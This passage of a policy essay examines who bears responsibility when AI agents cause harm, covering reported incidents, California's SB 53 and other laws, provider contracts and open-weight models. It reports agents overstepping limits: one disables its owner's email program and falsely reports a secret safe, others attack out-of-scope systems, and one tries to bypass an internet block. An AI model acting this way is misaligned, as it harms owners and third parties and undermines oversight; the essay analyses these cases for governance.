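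In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent that belonged to someone else and asked the agent to keep it. The agent had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was safe. The owner lost a working email set-up, and the message was still in the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't answer, who would be at fault if such an action did serious damage. The candidates are the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted it, the developers of the framework that gave it such wide access, and the company that trained the model.

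Their example is easier to settle if we ask who could have prevented it. The owner could have withheld the power to change the email program, and the framework could have required the owner's approval for such changes. The researcher could have chosen not to ask, but an agent that anyone can email will eventually receive a bad request. The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were partly trying to cause them and selected the cases they described. It is still useful evidence that an owner can be nominally responsible for an agent that follows strangers' instructions.

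### How far tests can stand in for commercial use

Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta arose in evaluations rather than in customers' hands. Evaluations differ from commercial use in ways that make bad behaviour more likely. The models had been told to hack into something, so attacking a computer wasn't in itself disobedient. Their mistake was about which computers they were allowed to attack. Dunmore never asks its agent to attack anything. The developers and AISI had also switched off filters that customers get by default.

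In some tests, OpenAI let its models reason for longer than customers can, and found that they were more likely to join the message exchange when they reasoned for longer. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. This result comes from the same hacking tests, so it is weak evidence about a shortage of tyres. But if it is even roughly right, counting breaches in tests without those instructions and software gives far too high an estimate for a finished product.

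The published rates vary too much for any customer to use them. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, apparently mainly because the set-ups differed. AISI gave every agent open internet access, while Anthropic's figures include many runs in which a model could have obtained access but did nothing wrong, and only the breaches that the review found.

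Some of the evidence does apply to ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get past the block on internet access and failed. Completing a spreadsheet is ordinary office work, and a missing document is the same kind of obstacle as a supplier running out of tyres. So the tendency to try to get around restrictions isn't confined to hacking exercises, although this agent too was working without the safeguards of a finished product.

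The organisational failures are even easier to imagine at other companies. Tarbox and Dunmore would be at least as likely as Anthropic and Irregular to misunderstand which of them had closed a connection. An on-call employee at any firm might see a warning and decide that the work can continue. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, asked Osmonbekov what chance other organisations have of containing these models if the developers can't. The comparison somewhat understates customers' chances, because Dunmore's agent has far narrower access than the agents in a hacking test, and Dunmore can cancel the card. But Dunmore has no team to read transcripts, and the leading developers took months to notice breaches in transcripts they already had.

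### How incidents become public

Most of the disclosures followed an earlier announcement or a news report. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. Meta confirmed its case after a news report. Irregular says it told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its May incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. If every developer followed that reasoning, the public would hear only about models that carried on, and the safer models that stopped would look as if they had never had the problem.

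Early disclosures were also weak evidence of how common such incidents are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta's and Google's cases added less evidence than they appeared to, because they came from the same contractor's mistake as Anthropic's.

The record probably contains too few incidents from ordinary customers. Anthropic could review 141,006 runs because it had the transcripts and a reason to look. A customer who loses money because of an agent may have only a bank statement as evidence, and may prefer not to tell its own clients. Lemkin was unusual in publicly describing his experience as it happened. But developers' internal incidents can also stay private if they harm nobody outside the company. OpenAI's warnings from May and June became public because of what happened in July.

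Independent investigations help, within limits, though no comparable service exists for customers. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its wording. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

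### The count

For this count, a party could have prevented an incident if it could have put a specific safeguard in place before the harm, such as closing a connection, suspending a test or adding a block in code. Better training doesn't qualify, because nobody could have been confident that it would work. *Agents of Chaos* set out to cause failures, so it isn't included.

| Case | The model's developer | A separate supplier of the product or test environment | A separate user of the model |
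|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | No | None involved |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Yes | Yes | None involved |
| Google and Irregular | Yes | Yes | None involved |
| Meta and Irregular | Yes | Yes | None involved |
| OpenAI and Irregular | Yes | Yes | None involved |
| AISI's 122 runs | No | None involved | Yes |
| Replit and Lemkin | No | Yes | No |
| The matplotlib agent | No | Perhaps | Yes |
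| **Clear cases out of eight** | **5** | **5** | **2** |

The developers' total depends on whether one counts cases or faults. The four Irregular cases came from one fault, so there were five faults in all. Developers could have prevented two of them, suppliers two and users two. One fault is counted twice because developers and Irregular share it. Someone who wants to blame mainly developers or mainly deployers can therefore choose a count that supports that view.

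The AISI row also requires a judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused to let AISI switch off their filters, but then AISI couldn't have measured what the models could do. Neither of the users in the last column is much like Dunmore. AISI is a specialist tester, and the person behind the matplotlib agent chose to run it without a company's product around it. Lemkin is the only ordinary paying customer in the table, and only his supplier could build the safeguard he needed.

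If training counted, developers would share responsibility for every incident, because a better-trained model might have acted differently each time. Even so, the Gemini case shows the risk of relying on training alone. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, but by then it was already inside their systems.

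## Duties on the developer alone: California's SB 53

Better training might have changed the outcome of every incident in the count, and in most of them only the model's developer could have provided that training. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places duties only on the developer, not on companies that build products on a model or organisations that use those products.

### Which developers the law covers

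The enacted text that AGORA reproduces defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, such as single additions and multiplications. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model that takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations for its first training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to.

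Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors doesn't count, so a new laboratory that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer, however capable its model was.

Suppose Lindqvist is over both thresholds. Tarbox and Dunmore have never trained a model of that size, so the law doesn't cover them.

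### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law's duties centre on catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident above the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
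- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item is the loss-of-control part of the definition. Because it mentions the user, Lindqvist has to consider how its model might escape Dunmore's control as well as its own. But SB 53 doesn't require Dunmore to keep any control over the model.

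The definition excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If a bug in Tarbox's code had sent each order ten times, the exclusion would probably apply to the extra orders, because the model placed each order only once. It wouldn't apply to the real tyre orders, because the model chose the seller.

The words "single incident" could also make a large difference. Suppose a new version of Lindqvist's model led 10,000 firms to lose €147,000 each in the same weekend. The total would be €1.47 billion, well over a billion dollars, but the statute doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether the losses would count as one incident or 10,000.

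California decided that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known loss of control so far, did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A cyberattack that no person directed is the kind of conduct on the list, but nobody has reported deaths or damage on the required scale.

### What developers must publish

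Lindqvist must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. It must also cover how Lindqvist reviews those measures before a release, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and makes sure its staff follow the process. Lindqvist must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

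Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and basic facts such as the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years.

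Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The law also protects employees who assess these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law.

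| Rule | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer | System provider or deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

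Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The middle-sized group has duties but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring them, although a court could award legal fees to an employee who successfully sued over retaliation.

### What the law leaves out

SB 53 sets no safety standard. It requires developers to describe their risk thresholds, but doesn't specify where those thresholds should be, which tests to run or how much risk should prevent a release. Two developers could choose very different thresholds and both comply. A developer can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, so ambitious promises carry more legal risk than modest ones.

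The legislature's findings state that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not make such care a duty. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to assess whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The enacted text only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

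The lighter approach has a reasonable defence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers who act on too little evidence may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for more may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Without required audits, though, the state has to rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they publish.

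Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has called for California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November 2026, the state also published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

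The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A breach of a published framework would also violate SB 53, but the penalty would be at most $1 million, and the complaint seeks court orders to change how OpenAI works. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

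Four nonprofit groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also names only developers as defendants.

SB 53 would have done almost nothing about Dunmore's tyres. The €147,000 loss is thousands of times too small to count as catastrophic under the law, and a developer's summary of catastrophic risks is unlikely to mention supplier lists. The most useful part of Lindqvist's transparency report would probably be its list of restrictions, which might warn against letting the model make payments without approval. Tarbox could ignore that warning without breaking SB 53, though it might be breaking its contract with Lindqvist. Dunmore could report an incident to the state as a member of the public but wouldn't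 have to.

### If Tarbox fine-tunes the model

Suppose Lindqvist used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, and Tarbox then uses 10²¹, about 1/300,000 of the original amount, to fine-tune it on purchasing records. It is unclear at first whether this makes Tarbox a frontier developer.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the threshold as cumulative, counting the initial training and later modifications. On that reading, the adapted model is still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and Tarbox used very little. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Tarbox is therefore probably not covered. If a court disagreed, Tarbox would have to publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a framework unless its revenue exceeded $500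 million.

Lindqvist's duties are also limited. If it hosts the adapted version for Tarbox, it is arguably releasing a modified model, but it owes a new transparency report only if the modification is substantial. Lindqvist explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial, and a developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to choose a test that requires a report for each one. Lindqvist should still consider fine-tuning when it assesses the original model, because releasing a model includes making it available for others to modify.

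So nobody has a clear duty under SB 53 to test the version that Dunmore actually uses, or to publish anything about it.

### Laws before and after SB 53

California's legislature had already passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and would have required them to set up governance programmes before training began. The final bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer's duties extended to the modified version. Tarbox would have been far below it, so Lindqvist would have remained responsible.

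Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill applied to the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. Pho reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks replacing the first with a narrower law was a mistake.

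New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because they all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier bill version required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered narrower than SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor can check whether Lindqvist did what it published, which addresses one of SB 53's main weaknesses.

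| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Required safety measures, including a shutdown capability |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Narrower test of causation when proposed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted in 2026 | Requires outside auditors |

### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

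SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, which lawyers call pre-emption. This had not happened by early December 2026. Federal attempts in the previous year consisted of an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

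Congress has considered blocking state AI laws more than once. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A new Justice Department task force has since taken over those challenges and will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits about advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

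White House pressure can also stop a state bill without a lawsuit. A Utah bill with the same thresholds as SB 53 passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The federal bill most likely to affect SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would have let states regulate deployers and users. California could then have added duties for a company like Dunmore but not for Lindqvist, the reverse of what it did in SB 53.

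In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which probably improves the new version's prospects. As of 2 December, states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

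### The argument for putting duties on providers alone

SB 53 doesn't depend on a claim that deployers have no responsibility at all. It expressly leaves everyone's duties under other laws in place. But there is an argument that providers alone should have the duty to prevent loss of control:

1. Loss of control comes from the model.
2. Only the provider can change the model or test it properly.
3. Duties belong with whoever is able to carry them out.

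Parts of this argument appear in the political debate. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws wrote in September 2026 that the leading laboratories have "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act, KTVU reported. In his complaint, Bonta argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

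Good evidence supports the first premise. When AISI ran seven models through the same exercise, Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions. But in other exercises, clearer instructions from AISI almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's out-of-bounds behaviour. An escape happens only when a model tries to leave its limits and its barriers fail, so it is misleading to attribute one only to the model.

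The premise becomes stronger as models become more capable. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly by finding previously unknown software flaws. Against an agent that can do this, the strength of a barrier also depends on the model. A catastrophe large enough for SB 53 to cover would probably involve that kind of capability. Dunmore's tyre orders did not involve it, and a €50,000 card limit would have stopped most of them regardless of the model.

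The second premise combines a claim about retraining with a claim about testing, and both are only partly true. When customers reach a model through the provider's interface, only the provider can retrain it, unless it offers fine-tuning. But anyone can change a model with open weights. Lindqvist can best test the model itself, while Tarbox is better at testing the product, including the gaps in Tarbox's own code.

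The third premise is the most plausible, but it doesn't support giving duties to providers alone. Dunmore can limit its card, and Tarbox can check sellers in code. If duties belong with whoever can carry them out, both companies should have some. Excluding them would require another reason.

The best reason to put duties on developers alone is enforcement. A regulator could supervise a few large developers much more closely than 10,000 organisations using their models. A single responsible company also couldn't claim that it had expected another to act, which would reduce the problem of many hands. Enforcement is a good reason to start with developers, and it may be enough for a catastrophe caused by a highly capable model. It is a weaker reason to exempt companies like Tarbox, because they are far fewer than their customers, and each one's code affects all its customers.

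The argument that Lindqvist should be responsible because it can change the model's training also supports stronger duties than those in SB 53, since a duty to publish its methods uses only part of that ability. Lindqvist's expertise is the reason for giving it the duty, but California also treats that expertise as a reason to let the company decide what the duty involves. Outside auditors would help only partly if they checked the company against its own rules.

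The Hugging Face attack prompted many of the recent demands for stronger laws, but it doesn't show who should have the duty when a customer runs the model. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, so putting the duty on it is easy to justify.

### Objections and replies

Providers can't see what each customer is doing, or know whether it is what the customer wanted. Lindqvist received Dunmore's supplier list with every task but had no reason to check thirty purchases against it. A defender of provider-only duties can reply that Lindqvist doesn't have to judge each order, because it can train the model to stop when its instructions leave no permitted option. Lindqvist can also require Tarbox to put spending limits in its code, and cut off Tarbox's access if it refuses.

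This is a good reply when the provider controls access. But Tarbox could switch to a provider with easier terms, and Lindqvist would need some way to check that the limits worked. If Tarbox bought the model through a cloud reseller, Lindqvist might not even see the traffic. Part of the objection also holds, because Tarbox would still have to do some of the preventive work, although Lindqvist, rather than the state, would require it.

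Small but capable developers can also escape the law. Suppose better training methods halve the number of operations needed to match a given model each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with 5 × 10²⁵, which would put the new model's developer outside SB 53 altogether. That developer could sell a model as dangerous as one that had required a published framework three years earlier.

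California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but it can't make them itself. Lawmakers could also define coverage by what a model can do, but a company may not know that until after training, whereas it can estimate computing power beforehand. The computing threshold is a convenient way to choose whom to supervise first, so long as legislators update it. The revenue test is harder to defend, because a company's sales are a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

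The remaining objection is that deployers will become careless if only providers have duties. In the invented calculation, better training by the provider cut attempts to leave limits from 100 to ten a year, and escapes from five to 0.5. If deployers then relaxed and their barriers failed 10% of the time instead of 5%, there would be one escape, which is still much better than five. The provider's improvement would be cancelled out only if barriers failed 50% of the time:

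10 × 0.5 = 5.

A slight loss of care therefore doesn't defeat the case for provider duties. But some deployers might remove their barriers completely, for example by letting an agent make payments without a limit or approval. If all deployers did this, every attempt would succeed and there would be ten escapes, twice as many as before the provider improved its training.

Defenders can reply that deployers have their own reasons to be careful. Dunmore's €147,000 loss gives it a strong incentive to set a lower card limit next time. But if its agent damages someone else's business, Dunmore has the same incentive to take care only if a contract or a court would make it pay.

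## Leaving responsibility with the deployer: contracts and open-weight models

California's SB 53 places duties only on developers, but when those developers sell access to their models, their terms usually hold customers responsible for most of what an agent does.

### The terms customers accept

One of the most direct clauses is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. It covers "dots", the company's autonomous agents, and states, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, and provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. If the agent buys things, they must monitor their accounts and take any errors to the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September.

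That clause is about OpenAI's own agents, but broader terms apply to a company like Tarbox that builds its own. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that the outputs are accurate and suitable. If Lindqvist used the same wording, Tarbox would be responsible to Lindqvist for all thirty tyre orders, because the model's outputs placed them. OpenAI does promise API customers an indemnity, which covers certain legal claims against them if its output infringes someone's intellectual property, but that wouldn't cover the tyre orders.

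Anthropic's commercial customers indemnify it against some third-party claims. ConductAtlas quotes terms from May 2026 that cover claims over the customer's inputs or over "use of the Services in violation of the Usage Policy". That wording fits a customer who misuses a model, but it is hard to apply to an agent that breaks the rules unprompted. Suppose Dunmore's agent, looking for tyres, logged in to a supplier's website with a password it had found online. The supplier might sue the model provider, which could then ask Tarbox to pay for an unauthorised login that neither Tarbox nor Dunmore wanted. The outcome would depend on whether a court saw the agent's choice as the customer's "use". Anthropic's consumer terms are clearer, since they make the user responsible for "all Actions".

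Meta planned to go further by requiring business customers to accept that they "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of its AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) explains that the clause would have covered even changes made by features that Meta switched on automatically. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), published on 9 November, describes "solely responsible" terms from a large, unnamed provider as if they already applied. The description fits Meta's terms, but Meta had paused them a few days earlier, and they never took effect.

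Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) attributes the pause to complaints from news publishers and others about web crawlers, and promises revised terms in early 2027. The pause therefore doesn't mean that Meta has changed its mind about AI errors. Meta did not pause its separate Business AI Terms, under which customers indemnify Meta against claims arising from their AI agents and Meta accepts no liability for lost profits.

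### How little comes back up the chain

Providers also limit their liability. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, Anthropic's commercial terms make neither side liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap what either can owe at the amount the customer paid in the last 12 months.

Suppose Lindqvist and Tarbox both use a cap like this. Dunmore pays Tarbox €12,000 a year, so it could recover at most €12,000 of its €147,000 loss. Tarbox pays Lindqvist €60,000 a year. If the same fault in the model cost 100 such customers €147,000 each, their losses would total €14.7 million. Tarbox would owe them up to €1.2 million, and Lindqvist would owe Tarbox up to €60,000, or 0.4% of the loss. Because the cap depends on fees rather than damage, Lindqvist's liability gives it almost no financial reason to fix the fault, although it might still lose customers.

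Tarbox is unlikely to promise much either. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, written by UK lawyers, suppliers often add a few clauses about agents to a standard software contract. They usually promise reasonable care or good industry practice, but refuse to guarantee what the agent will do. A promise of good industry practice could still help Dunmore, because the article suggests that such practice might include starting with tightly restricted agents on clearly defined tasks, whereas Tarbox sold an agent with an open browser.

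Tarbox could offer more. Loyal Agents, a research project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties that the model provider refuses. For example, Tarbox might promise to refund any purchase from an unlisted seller. This would cost it little, because one check in its code would prevent such purchases.

Customers aren't always bound by every term in a contract. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) recalls a 2007 case in which a US appeals court refused to enforce new terms that a telephone company had posted on its website without telling customers. OpenAI added its clause on agents in an update, so a customer who had no notice of it might argue that it isn't binding either. On 18 November, OpenAI also narrowed a waiver for businesses that use ChatGPT to talk to their own customers, after Digiday's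 *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* had reported lawyers' objections. The waiver now covers claims that arise from the business's own agent, and one lawyer thought customers could still sue for money.

### An old complaint about software

The Biden administration objected to this kind of contract in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It said software makers used their market power to disclaim liability, leaving users to bear the consequences of insecure products. It wanted Congress to stop them from disclaiming all liability and to put responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, not on end users or on open-source developers whose components a company had built into a commercial product.

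Policy has moved only partway since then. SB 53 and the laws that followed it in New York and Illinois put regulatory duties on developers, but they concern catastrophic risks and do not change ordinary contracts. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software. In the United States, Dickinson Wright found no federal statute on liability for AI agents as of November 2026, although senators have proposed one that would cover both the companies that build agents and those that run them. Meanwhile, the largest AI companies have made their disclaimers more explicit.

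### Regulated firms and their tools

In regulated industries, a firm is responsible for its work whatever tools it uses. Reed and colleagues examined UK rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and found that all of them assume the regulated firm can foresee and control risks. Financial regulation makes this assumption explicit through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which ties responsibility to named executives. If a London lender let an agent built on Lindqvist's model decide which borrowers could postpone a payment, and the agent treated some of them unfairly, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would pursue the lender and perhaps the executive in charge.

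This has practical advantages. The FCA already knows the lender, can inspect it and can take away its licence, while it may have no authority over Lindqvist. Borrowers have one firm to complain to. A large bank, unlike Dunmore, can also press its suppliers for better terms.

But the regime depends on firms identifying their risks, adding safeguards, watching for failures and correcting them, and a lender can't identify a risk that its supplier kept to itself or never noticed. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, warned of "a potential gap" between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible. Reed and colleagues add that the law doesn't hold people responsible for every failure of a machine or a human agent. Responsibility usually depends on what they could foresee and the precautions they took. A lender that took every reasonable precaution might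 escape blame for a fault it couldn't foresee, and under user-only regulation nobody else would have a duty.

Dickinson Wright summarises the American position outside regulated industries as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes a similar decision from 2024, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund rule that its website's chatbot had got wrong. Reed and colleagues explain that under a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which countries can choose to adopt, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This exception might well apply if a tyre seller received thirty orders from one stranger in a weekend, each for €4,900, because an honest seller could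 have been expected to query them.

Some banks now make customers responsible for payments made by their AI agents. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, describes new terms at Wells Fargo that apply from 24 November 2026. The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's, even when the agent exceeds its authority. It doesn't check or monitor the payments. A customer who withdraws an agent's authority must keep proof and remains responsible until the bank has been told. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have adopted similar terms, though Citi's don't apply to its own AI agents.

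Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised the hardest case for these terms, in which a customer does everything right and can prove that the agent was told to stop, but the agent carries on. In such a loss of control, the bank may be the only party able to block the payments. If a rule leaves the whole loss with the customer, the bank has little reason to develop a way to block them.

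### Open weights

Once a model's weights are public, the provider can no longer monitor or withdraw it, so the deployer's responsibility for it does not depend only on contract terms.

Publication also makes the provider's later improvements less effective. In the invented calculation for 10,000 organisations, better training reduced escapes from 5 to 0.5 a year because every customer received the new model. Suppose 4,000 organisations keep running an old copy of an open model. The expected number of escapes is then

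4,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 6,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 2.3.

Lindqvist can ask the 4,000 to update, but it may not know who they are.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports experts' view that liability may be hard to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. One person might remove its safety training, another might fine-tune it on purchasing records, and Tarbox might then build it into a product. Each could say that someone else caused the problem.

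European guidance leaves much of this unsettled. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change is significant. One sign of a significant change is that it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Lindqvist used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would be 10²⁶. Tarbox's fine-tuning used 10²¹, which is 100,000 times less. Tarbox could therefore train the model not to stop when it has no permitted option, without becoming its provider. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that Lindqvist would remain responsible for compliance, unless the new version went on the market under Tarbox's name. If Lindqvist had published the weights, it might never learn that the new version existed.

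Orrick recommends contracts that require anyone who modifies a model to report their changes and accept audits. Such contracts work between companies that know each other, but not with anonymous downloaders. They can also conflict with open publication, because the Act exempts some open models from certain duties only if people may freely use, change and share them. However, the Commission allows reasonable restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety.

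The 2023 cybersecurity strategy would have held the company selling the finished product responsible, rather than open-source developers. That seems right for Tarbox's product, since Tarbox chose the component and can test it. But Lindqvist is not a volunteer writing a small piece of code, and it had one chance to consider how strangers might change its model. Rules for deployers can't replace that judgment. Someone who downloads the weights anonymously and runs an agent from home is also a deployer, and a regulator would struggle even to find them.

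### The case for the deployer alone

One argument for leaving the whole burden on Dunmore is that Dunmore chose the task, granted the permissions, profits from the agent's work and could have refused to use it.

Dunmore did choose the task, but only in general terms. Reed and colleagues distinguish setting a goal, which only the user does, from choosing how to reach it, which an agent does for itself. Dunmore wanted its warehouses stocked, and the agent picked the seller and decided how many orders to place. Dunmore should have foreseen that an agent told to keep shelves full might buy too much, but it had less reason to expect purchases from a seller its instructions ruled out.

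The argument from permissions is stronger. Dunmore gave the agent a card with a €200,000 limit, and only Dunmore could have lowered it. However, Dunmore never gave permission to buy from unlisted sellers, and a deployer can set permissions only as precisely as the product allows. If Tarbox offered no browser restricted to approved sites, Dunmore had to choose between an open browser and none.

Profit is a good reason for Dunmore to compensate outsiders whom its agent harms but, like the benefit test, it doesn't single Dunmore out.

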